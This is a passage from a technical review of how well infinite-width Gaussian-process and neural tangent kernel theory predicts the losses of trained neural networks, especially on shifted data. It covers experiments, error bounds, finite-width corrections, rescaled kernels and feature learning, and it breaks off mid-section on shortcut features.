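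The intermediate fog levels are more informative. Adlam and colleagues report results at these levels for a convolutional network with all its settings tuned separately. Its accuracy was 55.2%, 48.0% and 40.9% at the second, third and fourth levels, compared with 51.9%, 44.5% and 38.0% for the NNGP. The network was 2.3 points more accurate than the NNGP on clean images, and the difference stayed between 1.2 and 3.5 points at all five fog levels. The NNGP therefore predicted the drop in accuracy well.

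The NNGP is much less successful with the other two measures, Brier score and log loss, which it underestimates in every row of the table. On clean images, the convolutional network's log loss is almost as high as that of guessing, although its accuracy is 57.6%.

The change in loss can be easier to predict than its level. Heavy fog raised the convolutional network's Brier score by 0.367, and the NNGP predicted a rise of 0.327. The fully connected network's score rose by 0.250, and the NNGP predicted 0.218. But this agreement depends on the training settings. The separately tuned convolutional network's Brier score rose by 0.499, about 50% more than predicted. In light fog, the NNGP predicted a small rise in log loss, but every network's log loss fell slightly.

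Adlam and colleagues also tested the models on images that belong to none of the ten classes. On photographs of house numbers from SVHN, the convolutional network gave its most likely class an average probability of 0.718, compared with 0.463 for the NNGP. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs from 100 other classes, the averages were 0.812 and 0.474. Accuracy and loss can't be compared on these images because they have no correct class.

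### Why accuracy can agree when log loss does not

Accuracy depends only on which output is largest, but log loss also depends on how much larger it is. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives one class an output of 2 and the others an output of 0 on each input. The softmax then gives the predicted class a probability of 45% and each of the others 6%. If a second classifier predicts the same classes but has outputs three times as large, its predicted class gets 98% and each of the others 0.2%.

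| Accuracy of both classifiers | Log loss, smaller outputs | Log loss, larger outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.60 | 2.42 |
| 30% | 2.20 | 4.22 |

The gap between the classifiers' log losses grows from 0.83 to 2.03 when the accuracy of both falls from 60% to 30%. A distribution shift can therefore widen the gap in log loss even if the NNGP predicts the accuracy perfectly.

The networks in the fog experiment had larger outputs relative to their accuracy for two reasons. First, cross-entropy training keeps increasing the outputs after a network has fitted the training images. Bayesian inference doesn't do this, because very large outputs are improbable under the prior. Since the network and the NNGP shared the same prior, Adlam and colleagues conclude that the training method is partly responsible for the network's overconfidence.

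Second, the NNGP's probabilities are averages over many functions, but each network is a single function. Suppose one function gives the first of two classes a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%. Each is 90% confident in its answer, but their average is 50%. If the first class is correct, the two functions have an average log loss of 1.20, while the averaged probabilities have a log loss of 0.69. The NNGP results in the table are therefore predictions for a large Bayesian ensemble. Predicting the loss of a single network would require averaging the log losses of individual posterior samples, which would give a higher number.

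Dividing a network's outputs by a constant fitted on validation data often corrects overconfidence when there is no shift. According to earlier research cited by Adlam and colleagues, this correction is unreliable on shifted data and can make the probabilities worse.

The fog experiment therefore doesn't show how well the NNGP would predict squared loss for networks trained with squared loss. Those networks have fixed target values, so their outputs don't keep growing.

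### More corruptions, but fewer matching networks

Adlam and colleagues also used the NNGP for regression on the class labels and tested it on a full benchmark of CIFAR-10 corruptions, which damage the images in many ways. Its median accuracy across all corruptions and strengths was 65.9% with the convolutional kernel and 56.1% with the fully connected one. The NTK was similarly robust.

The study compared the NNGP's results with published results for other networks and did not train networks with the same architectures as the kernels. The results show that the NNGP is a robust classifier, but they can't show whether it predicts the loss of the corresponding network.

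In another experiment, they replaced only the last layer of a trained network with an NNGP. They took EfficientNet-B3, an image network trained on the large ImageNet dataset, and continued training all its weights on CIFAR-10. They then used its features as inputs to a fully connected NNGP. The medians across all the corruptions were very close:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
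| Trained network | 89.4% | 0.155 | 0.320 |
| NNGP on the network's features | 89.6% | 0.153 | 0.374 |

However, this NNGP could only be computed after the network had been trained. The two models share the same features, which determine most of the response to a corruption, so their close match doesn't support predictions made before training.

### Moving the image

Moving a photograph slightly sideways changes almost every pixel value but not what the photograph shows. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues used such movements to test a prediction of the infinite-width limit. As explained earlier, sharing filters across positions has no effect on the NNGP or the NTK unless the network also has pooling, so a wide convolutional network without pooling should gain no robustness to movement from sharing its filters.

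The paper reports results for four kinds of ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10 and evaluated on test images shifted in random directions by increasing distances. In one version, the pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge, and in the other, zeros fill the gap. Each result is an average over 20 random seeds.

| Network | Width | How accuracy changed with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2,048 units | Fell quickly |
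| Convolutional, no pooling | 512 channels | Fell as quickly as for the fully connected network |
| Convolutional, no pooling, with weight decay | 128 channels | Fell much more slowly |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 512 channels | Fell the least |

The second row fits the prediction. The third shows that a finite network can become more robust than the limit implies, so an NNGP or NTK calculation would overestimate its OOD loss on moved images. But this network differed from the wide one in both width and weight decay, and we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

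The test is also indirect, because it compares finite networks with one another and reports only accuracy, with no curve for either kernel. The infinite-width theory doesn't imply that convolutional and fully connected networks should degrade at the same rate, since they have different kernels. A more exact test would compare the convolutional network with one that has separate filters at each position, since both have the same infinite-width limit.

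### The variance away from the training data

The predicted squared loss for a single network includes the posterior variance, which researchers can test without test labels. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, did so on a small two-dimensional dataset with training inputs in two clusters. They treated the task as regression, so the infinite-width posterior was exact. They sampled from the finite networks' Bayesian posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which avoids the mismatch between Bayesian inference and gradient descent.

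The spread of the finite networks' outputs was consistent with the infinite-width prediction, including away from the two clusters. Of the experiments on shifted inputs, this one matches most closely in training method. But it covers only a toy dataset and compares maps of the standard deviation, so it doesn't measure the error of the mean.

D'Angelo and Henning were mainly interested in whether the variance can identify unfamiliar inputs. They found that for common architectures it doesn't reflect where the training data lie, unlike the variance of a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel.

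Low variance also doesn't guarantee low error. They give the example of a model that allows only two functions, which differ everywhere. Once the training data rule out one of them, the posterior variance is zero at every input, however far from the data. If the correct rule is different far from the data, the model is wrong there even though its variance is zero. Lee, Bahri and colleagues found that the NNGP's variance was highly correlated with its error on ordinary test images, but this correlation may not hold under a shift.

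As explained earlier, the NNGP variance is generally too low, even in theory, for networks trained by plain gradient descent. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) proves that, without label noise, a Gaussian process with the NTK kernel has at least as much variance as an ensemble of such networks. It modifies each network's training so that the ensemble follows this Gaussian process, and suggests that the change should help under a shift, when ordinary ensembles may be overconfident.

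### How close existing work comes to the missing test

A direct test of the NNGP would measure the squared loss of finite networks on shifted data, using a training method that leads to the NNGP posterior. Yao, Yacoby and colleagues (2022) came close to this test in *An Empirical Analysis of the Advantages of Finite- v.s. Infinite-Width…*, but they did not shift the inputs. They sampled from the exact posterior of networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 200 units, and compared the networks' squared loss and log loss with the NNGP's. The targets were random functions of one variable, with 200 functions for each setting.

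When the target came from a different Gaussian process than the NNGP, the finite networks often had lower loss than the NNGP. This advantage grew with the mismatch between the two processes and shrank as the networks became wider. Yao and colleagues attribute it partly to the priors of finite networks, which give more probability than the NNGP to large components at every frequency. This lets the networks adapt to targets that are unlikely under the NNGP. When they removed the high frequencies from the prior, the networks' loss rose.

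Here, the NNGP overestimated the loss of narrow Bayesian networks even without input shift. Real targets are almost never samples from the NNGP, so the same effect could appear on shifted data. Its size there is unknown because the prior has more influence on both models' predictions far from the training data.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not filled the gap. Elsharkawy and colleagues tested only on data from the training distribution. So did Lauditi and colleagues, who trained networks of several widths with noisy gradient descent, which suits the NNGP, and found that the match with the NNGP varied with width. *Algorithmic Task Capture*, the 2026 work on infinite transformers, included a shift to longer inputs but did not compare the results with predicted losses.

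Theory has advanced more than testing. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) derives the OOD loss of linear models during SGD training, but the result does not cover trained nonlinear networks.

### Which shifts researchers have tested

The table sorts the available evidence by the kind of shift.

| Kind of shift | Infinite-width prediction | What researchers compared with trained networks |
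|---|---|---|
| Same images, new probabilities | NTK | Squared loss |
| Fog | NNGP | Accuracy, Brier score and log loss |
| Images from unfamiliar classes | NNGP | Confidence only |
| Moved images | Qualitative only | Accuracy |
| Inputs away from two clusters | NNGP | Spread of the outputs |
| Longer or shorter inputs | NTK | Nothing; the test used kernel regression |
| Changed labelling rule | Formula for linear regression | Nothing |

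Trained networks match the predicted loss most closely under the mildest kind of shift. When the test images come from the same set as the training images, the training labels constrain the predictions at or near most test inputs. With fog or a change of camera, predictions depend more on how the kernel relates the new images to the training images, so a kernel error that has little effect on ordinary test images could have a large effect on the loss.

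The table includes no natural shifts. Artificial fog changes every image in a known way and keeps its label, whereas photographs from another country or a later year can differ in many ways at once, including how often each class appears and how people assign labels. The layer-normalisation experiments on proteins and faces used more realistic shifts, but compared finite networks only with one another.

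For small images, adding the NNGP's squared loss to an existing benchmark would take little extra work, because each corrupted test set requires only the last steps of the calculation. Training the networks with one of the procedures that lead to the NNGP posterior is harder. A test also requires many networks per architecture, to separate errors in the mean from errors in the variance, and an unshifted test set, to measure how much of the error existed before the shift.

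## How wide must a network be for the prediction to hold?

The necessary width grows with the number of training examples, so no single width is enough for every problem. A network with 1,000 hidden units can be wide enough for 100 examples but too narrow for 50,000. For a fixed training set, the infinite-width prediction becomes more accurate as the network gets wider, and theorems bound the remaining error. When the width is comparable to the number of training examples, the NNGP's main error for fully connected Bayesian networks is in the variance, and multiplying the kernel by a single number corrects most of it.

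### From a distance between distributions to an error in the loss

The theorems use the quadratic Wasserstein distance, W. If we pair the possible outputs of a finite network at a test input with those of its Gaussian limit, W is the smallest possible root-mean-square difference within pairs.

The square roots of the actual and predicted expected losses differ by at most this distance, W, which replaces the root-mean-square difference between outputs in the earlier bound.

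In the earlier example with two training points, the predicted loss of one network at 45 degrees is 0.152. If W is 0.05 there, the actual loss lies between 0.116 and 0.194. For a whole test distribution, W becomes the square root of the average of W² over the test inputs.

### A bound for trained networks

Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, bound this distance for networks with one hidden layer. Plain gradient descent trains both layers, so the limit is the Gaussian distribution with the NTK mean and variance. At training time t, a network with n hidden units and d input coordinates satisfies

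W² ≤ r [a₁ log n / (ℓ³nd) + a₂d(1 + t⁸) / (ℓʳn^(r/4))].

Here ℓ is the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix on the training inputs, r is a constant of at least 5, and a₁ and a₂ do not depend on n, d or t. For a fixed training time, the first term dominates at large widths, so W shrinks at least as fast as √(log n / n). Widening the network from 1,000 to 10,000 units then lowers the bound on W by a factor of about 2.7.

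The proof first compares the network with its linear approximation, then compares that approximation with the Gaussian limit. The factor t⁸ comes from rare initialisations in which the network's own kernel is badly behaved, and it is unclear whether the error can grow this fast. Mosig García and colleagues conclude that the training time t may grow as any power of the width n. However, their result for the second comparison contains an error term proportional to (1 + t²)/n, which the final formula leaves out. With that term included, the bound shrinks only if t grows more slowly than √n.

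The theorem assumes independent standard Gaussian initial weights and a positive ℓ. The nonlinearity and its derivative must be bounded and must not change abruptly. This excludes ReLU, although the result probably holds for ReLU too. The width must also exceed roughly 1/ℓ² times factors that depend on the training data.

The theorem applies to any test input, inside or outside the training distribution. But a₁ and a₂ depend on the input, and the theorem does not limit how much they grow as the input moves away from the data. A width that is large enough for ordinary test inputs may therefore be too small after a distribution shift. The required width also depends on the training set, because adding examples can only lower ℓ or leave it unchanged, and halving ℓ makes the first term eight times larger.

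In a simulation, Mosig García and colleagues trained 10,000 sigmoid networks at each of several widths between 2 and 256, using a single training point. The measured distance fell roughly as a power of the width. The theorem does not give numerical values for the constants in its bound, so the bound cannot give a minimum width for a real task.

### A bound for whole functions

In October 2026, Wiederhold and colleagues proved a bound on the difference between a network and its limit that holds at all inputs in a closed and bounded set together, rather than at one test input. Their result covers untrained networks with one hidden layer and a polynomial nonlinearity. The network and the NNGP can be paired so that the largest difference between the two functions on the set has a root-mean-square value of at most C/√n.

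The argument starts from an older bound for a network of width n on a finite list of M inputs. The total error in that bound is of order √(M/n), so it is informative only if the width exceeds the number of inputs. Dividing the total by √M gives an error per input of order 1/√n, however long the list is, so the inputs can form an arbitrarily fine grid. With a polynomial nonlinearity, the network's output is a polynomial in the inputs. It cannot have arbitrarily sharp peaks between grid points, so its values on the grid limit how large it can be elsewhere.

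Earlier results of this kind mostly required inputs on a sphere. One result allowed inputs anywhere in a ball and networks of any depth, but its error bound shrank with the width n as n^(−1/8). At that rate, halving the error takes a network 256 times as wide, compared with 4 times as wide at a rate of 1/√n.

The bound covers a distribution shift if the chosen set is large enough to contain both the training and test inputs. Its constant depends on that set and includes the factor (r + 1)ᵈ for a polynomial nonlinearity of degree r and d input coordinates. With a quadratic nonlinearity and ten input coordinates, this factor is 59,049, so cancelling it would take a width of about 3.5 billion. The actual error may be far smaller, but the bound is of little practical use for images. The proof also does not cover ReLU or tanh, for which the same method would give a slower rate that worsens with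 the input dimension.

A bound on the Gaussian approximation's error for untrained networks does not directly apply to trained ones. Conditioning on labels selects functions that were improbable before training, and more labels select rarer functions. The approximation can be poor for these rare functions even when it is accurate for typical random ones.

### Why finite networks are not exactly Gaussian

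We can calculate the leading error instead of bounding it. In a finite network with random output weights, the odd cumulants of the output vanish by symmetry. The fourth cumulant, which is zero for a Gaussian, is of order 1/n. For the ReLU network in the earlier examples, the output has variance 1 and fourth cumulant 15/n. At a width of 100 this is 0.15, so very large outputs are somewhat more common than under a Gaussian.

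Naveh and colleagues use the fourth cumulant to correct the NNGP posterior, for networks trained with noise and weight decay. Let M = (K_train + λI)⁻¹ and α = My. The mean output becomes

μ(x) + (1/6n) Σ Ũ(x; xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) (αᵢαⱼαₖ − 3Mᵢⱼαₖ),

up to terms of order 1/n². The sum runs over all triples of training inputs. To get Ũ, take n times the fourth cumulant of the outputs at x, xᵢ, xⱼ and xₖ, and subtract the value that the Gaussian process would predict for it from the training inputs.

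With one ReLU training input, label y and no ridge, the corrected mean at 90 degrees works out to

y/π + (3y − y³)/(πn).

At a width of 100, the correction raises the mean from 0.318 to 0.325 for a label of 1 and lowers it from 0.955 to 0.898 for a label of 3. Unlike the infinite-width mean, the correction is not proportional to the label, because an unexpectedly large label makes some of the network's possible kernels more probable than others.

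Finite width also changes the variance. The infinite-width variance doesn't depend on the labels, but the finite-width correction does. At 90 degrees, the correction is zero for a label of 1 and about 6/n for a label of 3.

### How the correction depends on the amount of data

Naveh and colleagues calculated the correction to the mean for a quadratic target with inputs on a sphere. The correction grew in proportion to the number of training examples, P, at first, then peaked and declined. For large training sets, both the correction and the NNGP's own error fell as 1/P.

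At one end of this curve, there is no training data and the mean is zero at every width, so there is nothing to correct. At the other end, there is plenty of data and the NNGP has learned the target, and the correction depends on the target only through the NNGP's remaining error.

The decline may not happen on shifted data, because it depends partly on Ũ shrinking as the training inputs become dense around the test input. If the test inputs vary in a direction missing from the training data, Ũ can remain large, so more examples would not necessarily remove the finite-width error.

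In experiments with one hidden layer, the squared difference between the trained networks' average outputs and the NNGP mean fell as 1/n² at widths n above about 500, as expected for an error of order 1/n. Adding the correction reduced the squared difference by more than a factor of ten. But below a width of about 100, the correction made the prediction worse because higher-order terms were no longer small. These thresholds are for a small synthetic task and do not apply to networks in general.

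Without pooling, a convolutional network has the same NNGP as a network with separate filters at each position. Their fourth cumulants differ, so sharing filters first has an effect in the correction of order 1/n. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network trained with noise had a lower loss than its NNGP at some finite widths, and its loss approached the NNGP's as the number of channels grew.

### When the training set grows with the width

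The results so far keep the training set fixed while the network gets wider. In practice, there are often more training examples than hidden units. The fully connected networks in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues had 45,000 examples and 2,048 units per layer, a ratio of about 22.

The ratio of width to number of training examples matters because width limits the rank of the kernel matrix. In a finite network, the kernel matrix of the last hidden layer is an average of n rank-one matrices, one per hidden unit, so its rank is at most n. With more training examples than units, this matrix is singular, whereas the infinite-width kernel matrix is usually invertible. The two matrices can therefore behave very differently in the posterior formulas even when all their entries are close.

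In the proportional regime, P and n grow together at a fixed ratio P/n, so infinite width alone does not make the NNGP exact. The NNGP is the special case in which P/n goes to zero.

### The rescaled kernel

A finite random network is a mixture of Gaussian processes with different kernels. The simplest approximation assumes these kernels differ only in size, so each equals QK, where K is the NNGP kernel and Q is a random number. For one hidden layer, Q is the average of n squared standard Gaussian variables, so it has mean 1 and variance 2/n. Its log density is approximately −(n/2)(Q − 1 − ln Q), plus a constant.

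Training changes which values of Q are probable. Without label noise, the log probability of the training labels is

−(P/2) ln Q − yᵀK_train⁻¹y / (2Q),

plus a constant. One part of the total grows with n and the other with P. When both are large, the posterior concentrates at the value of Q where their sum is highest, which satisfies

Q² + (P/n − 1)Q = (P/n)s, where s = yᵀK_train⁻¹y / P.

The number s compares the labels with typical draws from the NNGP. It averages 1 for labels drawn from the NNGP and is lower for labels that are smoother or smaller in magnitude than those draws. Q is 1 at every ratio of examples to units when s is 1, but falls as that ratio rises when s is below 1.

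With L hidden layers of equal width, Q = qᴸ, where q satisfies qᴸ⁺¹ + (P/n − 1)qᴸ = (P/n)s. The table gives Q for s = 0.25.

| Training examples per hidden unit (P/n) | Q, one hidden layer | Q, five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.927 | 0.715 |
| 0.5 | 0.683 | 0.384 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.315 |
| 2.5 | 0.340 | 0.275 |

At 0.1 examples per unit, the NNGP overestimates the variance by about 8% with one hidden layer, but by 40% with five. A width that is sufficient for a shallow network can therefore be too small for a deep one trained on the same number of examples.

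Replacing K with QK in the posterior formulas gives

mean: k(x)ᵀ(K_train + (λ/Q)I)⁻¹y,

variance: Q [K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K_train + (λ/Q)I)⁻¹k(x)].

Without label noise, the rescaling multiplies the variance by Q and leaves the mean unchanged. With noise, the mean becomes what it would be with a ridge of λ/Q.

In the two-point example, the NNGP predicts a loss of 1.674 for one network at 180 degrees, of which 0.887 is variance. With Q = 0.5, the loss falls to 1.231 at 180 degrees and from 0.152 to 0.085 at 45 degrees. The loss on the far side of the circle is then 14 times the loss between the training points, instead of 11 times, so the relative effect of the shift is larger.

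If the labels have noise of variance 0.1, setting Q to 0.5 doubles the effective ridge to 0.2. The loss at 180 degrees then falls from 1.725 to 1.309, although the squared error of the mean rises from 0.826 to 0.854.

The rescaled kernel may help explain why, in the CIFAR-10 comparison, the NNGP mean predicted the loss of an ensemble of fully connected networks to within 3% despite the ratio of 22. A rescaling that changes only the variance would not change the ensemble's loss. But those networks were trained with ordinary gradient descent, and the theory assumes Bayesian inference, so this agreement is suggestive at best.

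### Testing the rescaled kernel

Baglioni, Keup and colleagues extend this approach to deep non-linear networks in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (May 2026). In a linear network, each layer's random kernel matrix follows a Wishart distribution, the distribution of a sum of products of Gaussian vectors. This makes the reduction to one number per layer exact. For non-linear networks, they assume that the kernels fluctuate the same way around the NNGP kernel, an assumption they call the equivalent Wishart ansatz.

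They first checked the assumption on untrained networks, where it described the random kernels' fluctuations much better than a Gaussian approximation did, including the asymmetry between unusually large and unusually small kernels. The remaining errors grew with depth and were small for erf (an S-shaped nonlinearity) but larger for ReLU.

The main experiments compared predicted losses with those of trained networks. Most used 200 units per layer and up to 500 training examples, with depths up to about ten hidden layers. The largest used about 1,000 examples. The tasks were

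- telling 0s from 1s in MNIST,
- telling cars from planes in CIFAR-10, and
- learning a linear function of Gaussian inputs.

The networks were trained with noise and weight decay, and each measurement was an average over about ten million steps. A second sampling method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, served as a check.

The NNGP's predicted losses were often wrong, and for deeper networks they could even change in the wrong direction as depth increased. Baglioni and colleagues found that the rescaled kernel removed 95.3% of the NNGP's squared relative error in the test loss for erf networks and 97.0% for ReLU networks, leaving a typical error about a fifth as large. For the training loss, the reductions were 99.0% and 97.8%.

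On the Gaussian data, the loss of ReLU networks crossed from one side of the NNGP prediction to the other as depth increased past about three layers. A correction of order 1/n could not have caused this crossing, because it is proportional to depth and so never changes sign.

With ten outputs, Q becomes a 10 × 10 matrix, so outputs that are independent in the NNGP influence one another. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small images of clothing, the predicted test error was within 5% of the measured error for networks with up to five layers and two training examples per unit.

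### Two ways the rescaled kernel fails

Both systematic deviations appeared in deep networks with many examples per unit. In the first, the prediction for ReLU networks worsened steadily beyond three layers on Gaussian data with 2.5 examples per unit. For erf networks in the same setting, the error in the test loss stayed within about 5–8%. The approximation introduces a small error at each layer, and these errors probably accumulate.

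The second deviation was abrupt. ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10, again with 2.5 examples per unit, had much lower training and test losses than predicted once they had six or more layers. The losses first settled on a plateau that matched the rescaled kernel's predictions, and later dropped. The plateau could last for millions of steps, long enough to look like equilibrium.

Four sampling methods gave the same result, and the drop became sharper when width and training set grew together. The drop is therefore unlikely to come from one faulty algorithm or from the networks being too small. Baglioni and colleagues know of no mechanism that explains it. Because of this drop, whether the prediction holds for a deep network can depend on how long training continues.

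### Local changes in convolutional kernels

A single factor Q is too simple for convolutional networks. For one convolutional layer without pooling, the corrected kernel is

(1/p) Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ(x, x'),

where p is the number of positions and Kᵢⱼ compares position i in one image with position j in the other. With infinitely many channels, Q is the identity matrix, so only pairs with i = j count. With fewer channels, the training data can give some positions more weight than others and bring in pairs of different positions. In deeper networks, the weights apply to pairs of paths through the layers.

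Because Q now changes the parts of the kernel by different amounts, the mean prediction can change even without label noise. Baglioni and colleagues tested this on 500 FashionMNIST images of pullovers and coats, using convolutional networks with three and four layers. The theory reproduced much of the change in the mean on individual test images, as well as the increase in variance. In a ten-class version of the task, it overestimated many of the changes in the mean.

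In the pullover and coat task, networks with fewer channels had a higher test error, but in the CIFAR-10 comparison, networks with pooling had a lower loss than the NNGP. The local correction has therefore not explained the CIFAR-10 gap, although the training methods and the amounts of data also differed.

### When the kernel changes direction

Directional changes to a kernel make it more sensitive to the features that matter for the task, while rescaling only makes it larger or smaller. In *From Kernels to Features*, Rubin, Fischer and colleagues (2025) ask why theories that allow only rescaling can still predict the outputs of networks that learn features.

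They answer this for linear networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the output weights have variance of order 1/n², which makes even very wide networks learn features. Training then adds a new term to the kernel,

K'(x, x') = K(x, x') + c u(x) u(x'), where u(x) = k(x)ᵀa.

Here c is a positive number, and a is the list of average training errors divided by the ridge. The new term strengthens the kernel along the function the network is learning. With K', the mean prediction is the sum of a's entries multiplied by the new kernel values, which equals

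k(x)ᵀa + c u(x)(aᵀK_train a) = (1 + c aᵀK_train a) k(x)ᵀa.

A kernel rescaled by Q = 1 + c aᵀK_train a gives the same prediction, so we cannot tell from the mean whether the kernel has changed direction or only size.

In these feature-learning networks, the covariance of the outputs adapts to the directions that matter for the task, which a rescaled kernel misses. When the output weights have the usual variance of 1/n, the theory needs additional corrections for fluctuations. At this variance, the different approaches gave similar average outputs in the experiments, which used 80 training examples, 100 hidden units and 200 input coordinates.

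For non-linear networks, even predicting the mean can require a directional change to the kernel. Rubin and colleagues' theory predicts a change in how the number of examples needed to learn a task scales, while a rescaled kernel keeps the NNGP's scaling. Their theory requires a much larger calculation, because the unknowns include a value for every training example instead of one factor per layer.

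This result limits what we can conclude from the good match in the 2026 experiments. Baglioni and colleagues found that rescaling also predicted the test loss of four-layer ReLU networks in the feature-learning setting, where almost all the improvement came from lower variance. But the task was to distinguish cars from planes with 1,000 examples, and they acknowledge that other tasks may change the mean in ways that rescaling cannot describe.

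### Applying the corrections to shifted data

These studies tested their corrections only on inputs from the training distribution, so the high accuracy of the rescaled kernel may not hold under a distribution shift.

Calculating a corrected OOD loss would take little extra work. Q depends only on the training inputs, the labels, the ridge and the architecture, so the same value applies to every test distribution. For a fully connected network without label noise, the correction would multiply the NNGP's posterior variance by Q at every test input, however unusual.

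Researchers could check this without test labels by training many networks, measuring the variance of their outputs at ordinary and shifted inputs, and dividing it by the NNGP variance. A constant ratio would support rescaling. If the ratio changed with the direction of the shift, the kernel would have changed in direction as well as scale, and a Q that corrects the loss on ordinary test data could give the wrong loss on shifted data.

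## When does feature learning make the prediction fail?

The NNGP prediction fails when training changes which differences between inputs the network responds to, because the NNGP kernel does not depend on the labels. After a distribution shift, the predicted loss is too high if the network has learned features that still work on the new inputs, and it can be too low if the network has learned a shortcut that no longer works. Widening the network removes this error only under a scaling in which feature learning disappears as width grows.

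### Why labels cannot change the NNGP kernel

A finite random network is a mixture of Gaussian processes with different kernels, and Bayesian training can favour the kernels that fit the labels well. At infinite width the kernels become identical, so training can no longer do this. Pleiss and Cunningham make this argument formally in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*. They quote Radford Neal, who called the limit "disappointing" because infinite networks have no hidden units that represent hidden features.

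Deep Gaussian processes, in which each layer is itself a Gaussian process, show how widening a model can make it less adaptable. These models can represent any function at any width, so widening them does not add capacity. A two-layer model of width 1 fitted a noisy step function well. Its kernel had adapted to the data, with strong correlations between points on the same side of the jump and weak ones between points on opposite sides. As the width grew, the kernel approached one that depends only on the distance between inputs, and the fit at the jump got worse.

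Neural networks need enough width to represent the target, but networks trained with weight decay did worse beyond a certain width. The best width was at most 16 units on small datasets with few input dimensions and around 500 units for sufficiently deep networks on CIFAR-10. Networks trained without weight decay did not necessarily do worse beyond a certain width.

### A different infinite-width limit

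A network can keep learning features at infinite width if its output is scaled differently. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, compare two scalings for a network with one hidden layer:

NTK scaling: f(x) = (1/√n) Σ v_j φ(h_j(x)), with a learning rate that does not depend on n,

mean-field scaling: f(x) = (1/n) Σ v_j φ(h_j(x)), with a learning rate proportional to n.

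Under both NTK and mean-field scaling, the output weights v_j start with a typical size of 1. Under NTK scaling, the gradient for each pre-activation h_j has size 1/√n, so a training step changes h_j by about 1/√n. Under mean-field scaling, the gradient has size 1/n but the learning rate is n times larger, so the change in h_j does not shrink with width. At a width of 10,000, the typical change is of order 0.01 under NTK scaling and of order 1 under mean-field scaling.

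The output changes by a finite amount under both scalings, but only under mean-field scaling does the kernel change noticeably too.

For deeper networks, Yang and Hu propose the maximal update parametrisation, which lets every layer change as much as possible without making the outputs diverge. They also prove that when training is stable and changes the output, any scaling in a broad family has an infinite-width limit in which either the hidden features change or the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The proof covers tanh and a smooth version of ReLU. The usual parametrisation, with a learning rate small enough to be stable at large width, leads to a fixed kernel.

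The feature-learning limit also changes the variance term of the OOD loss. The untrained network's output goes to zero everywhere, and the trained network's output no longer depends on the random initial weights. A single network therefore has the same loss as an ensemble, whereas the NNGP predicts that variance adds to a single network's loss, sometimes by a large amount on shifted inputs.

### Agreement across widths

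Practical networks can come close to this limit. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained networks of many widths under the maximal update parametrisation. They looked for the width beyond which further widening made little difference:

- about 128 channels for residual networks during one pass through the five million images of CIFAR-5m,
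- about 512 channels on ImageNet during four passes, and
- about 4,000 units for Transformers during one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

The networks agreed in average loss, and as width increased, their outputs on individual test examples, their internal kernels and the Transformers' attention patterns also converged. Vyas and colleagues did not find this consistency under NTK scaling.

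The networks therefore appear to approach a common limit, but that limit is not the NNGP, so convergence with increasing width does not confirm an NNGP prediction. The study did not test shifted inputs.

On the harder tasks, narrow networks matched wide ones early in training and fell behind later. Averaging many narrow networks did not close the gap, so variance between initialisations was not the main cause. Repeating the training data caused further differences between widths. When networks trained repeatedly on the same 200,000 images, the training loss still depended on width at the largest widths tested, although the differences in test performance disappeared.

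### When the learned feature is the right one

The earlier linear example shows how much a change in the kernel can matter. The target is the first of D coordinates, and the others each have variance s in the test distribution. With aD training examples, the formula of Canatar and colleagues gives a loss of (1 − a)² + a(1 − a)s for the mean prediction of the linear NNGP kernel.

A predictor that uses only the first coordinate, with the correct weight, has zero loss for every s. To see what happens in between, suppose feature learning has multiplied the first coordinate's term in the kernel by C. The same formula then gives

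OOD loss = [(1 − a)² + a(1 − a)s] / (1 − a + aC)².

The table shows the result at a = 0.5.

| Emphasis on the relevant coordinate (C) | s = 0 | s = 1 (no shift) | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed NNGP kernel) | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1.250 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| Relevant coordinate only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any finite C, the shift to s = 4 multiplies the loss by 2.5. The fixed kernel therefore predicts the relative increase correctly but greatly overestimates the loss itself. This exact cancellation is specific to this example, where all the irrelevant coordinates are alike.

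The calculation treats C as fixed before the training examples are drawn, but a real network learns its kernel from the same examples it fits.

A network can also learn features without finding the right coordinate. In the fully connected linear networks discussed earlier, the learned change to the kernel does not affect the mean prediction when there is no ridge.

Training that favours sparse solutions can identify a single relevant coordinate from far fewer than D examples, because it tends to set irrelevant coefficients to zero. Yang and Hu describe earlier work on a toy model in which small initial weights have this effect by favouring solutions with a small sum of absolute values of the coefficients. Large initial weights instead favour a small sum of squares.

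### When the learned feature is a shortcut

Now suppose a second coordinate is an exact copy of the first in every training example, but independent of it at test time. The target is still the first coordinate, and both coordinates have variance 1. With plenty of data and no ridge, the linear NNGP kernel weights the two equally and predicts (x₁ + x₂)/2, so its OOD loss is 0.5.

A network that has learned to use only x₁ has a loss of 0, and one that uses only x₂ has a loss of 2. Both networks and the kernel are perfect on the training distribution, so we can't tell them apart using ordinary validation data. The fixed kernel uses both features, but it still gives more weight to a shortcut with a larger scale. If x₂ is twice x₁ in training and keeps the same variance at test time, the kernel's loss rises to 1.28.

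*When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) includes an experiment with a similar shortcut. Each input contains a context cue and two features, and each feature indicates category 1 or 2. The correct answer is the category indicated by the first feature in context 1 and by the second feature in context 2.

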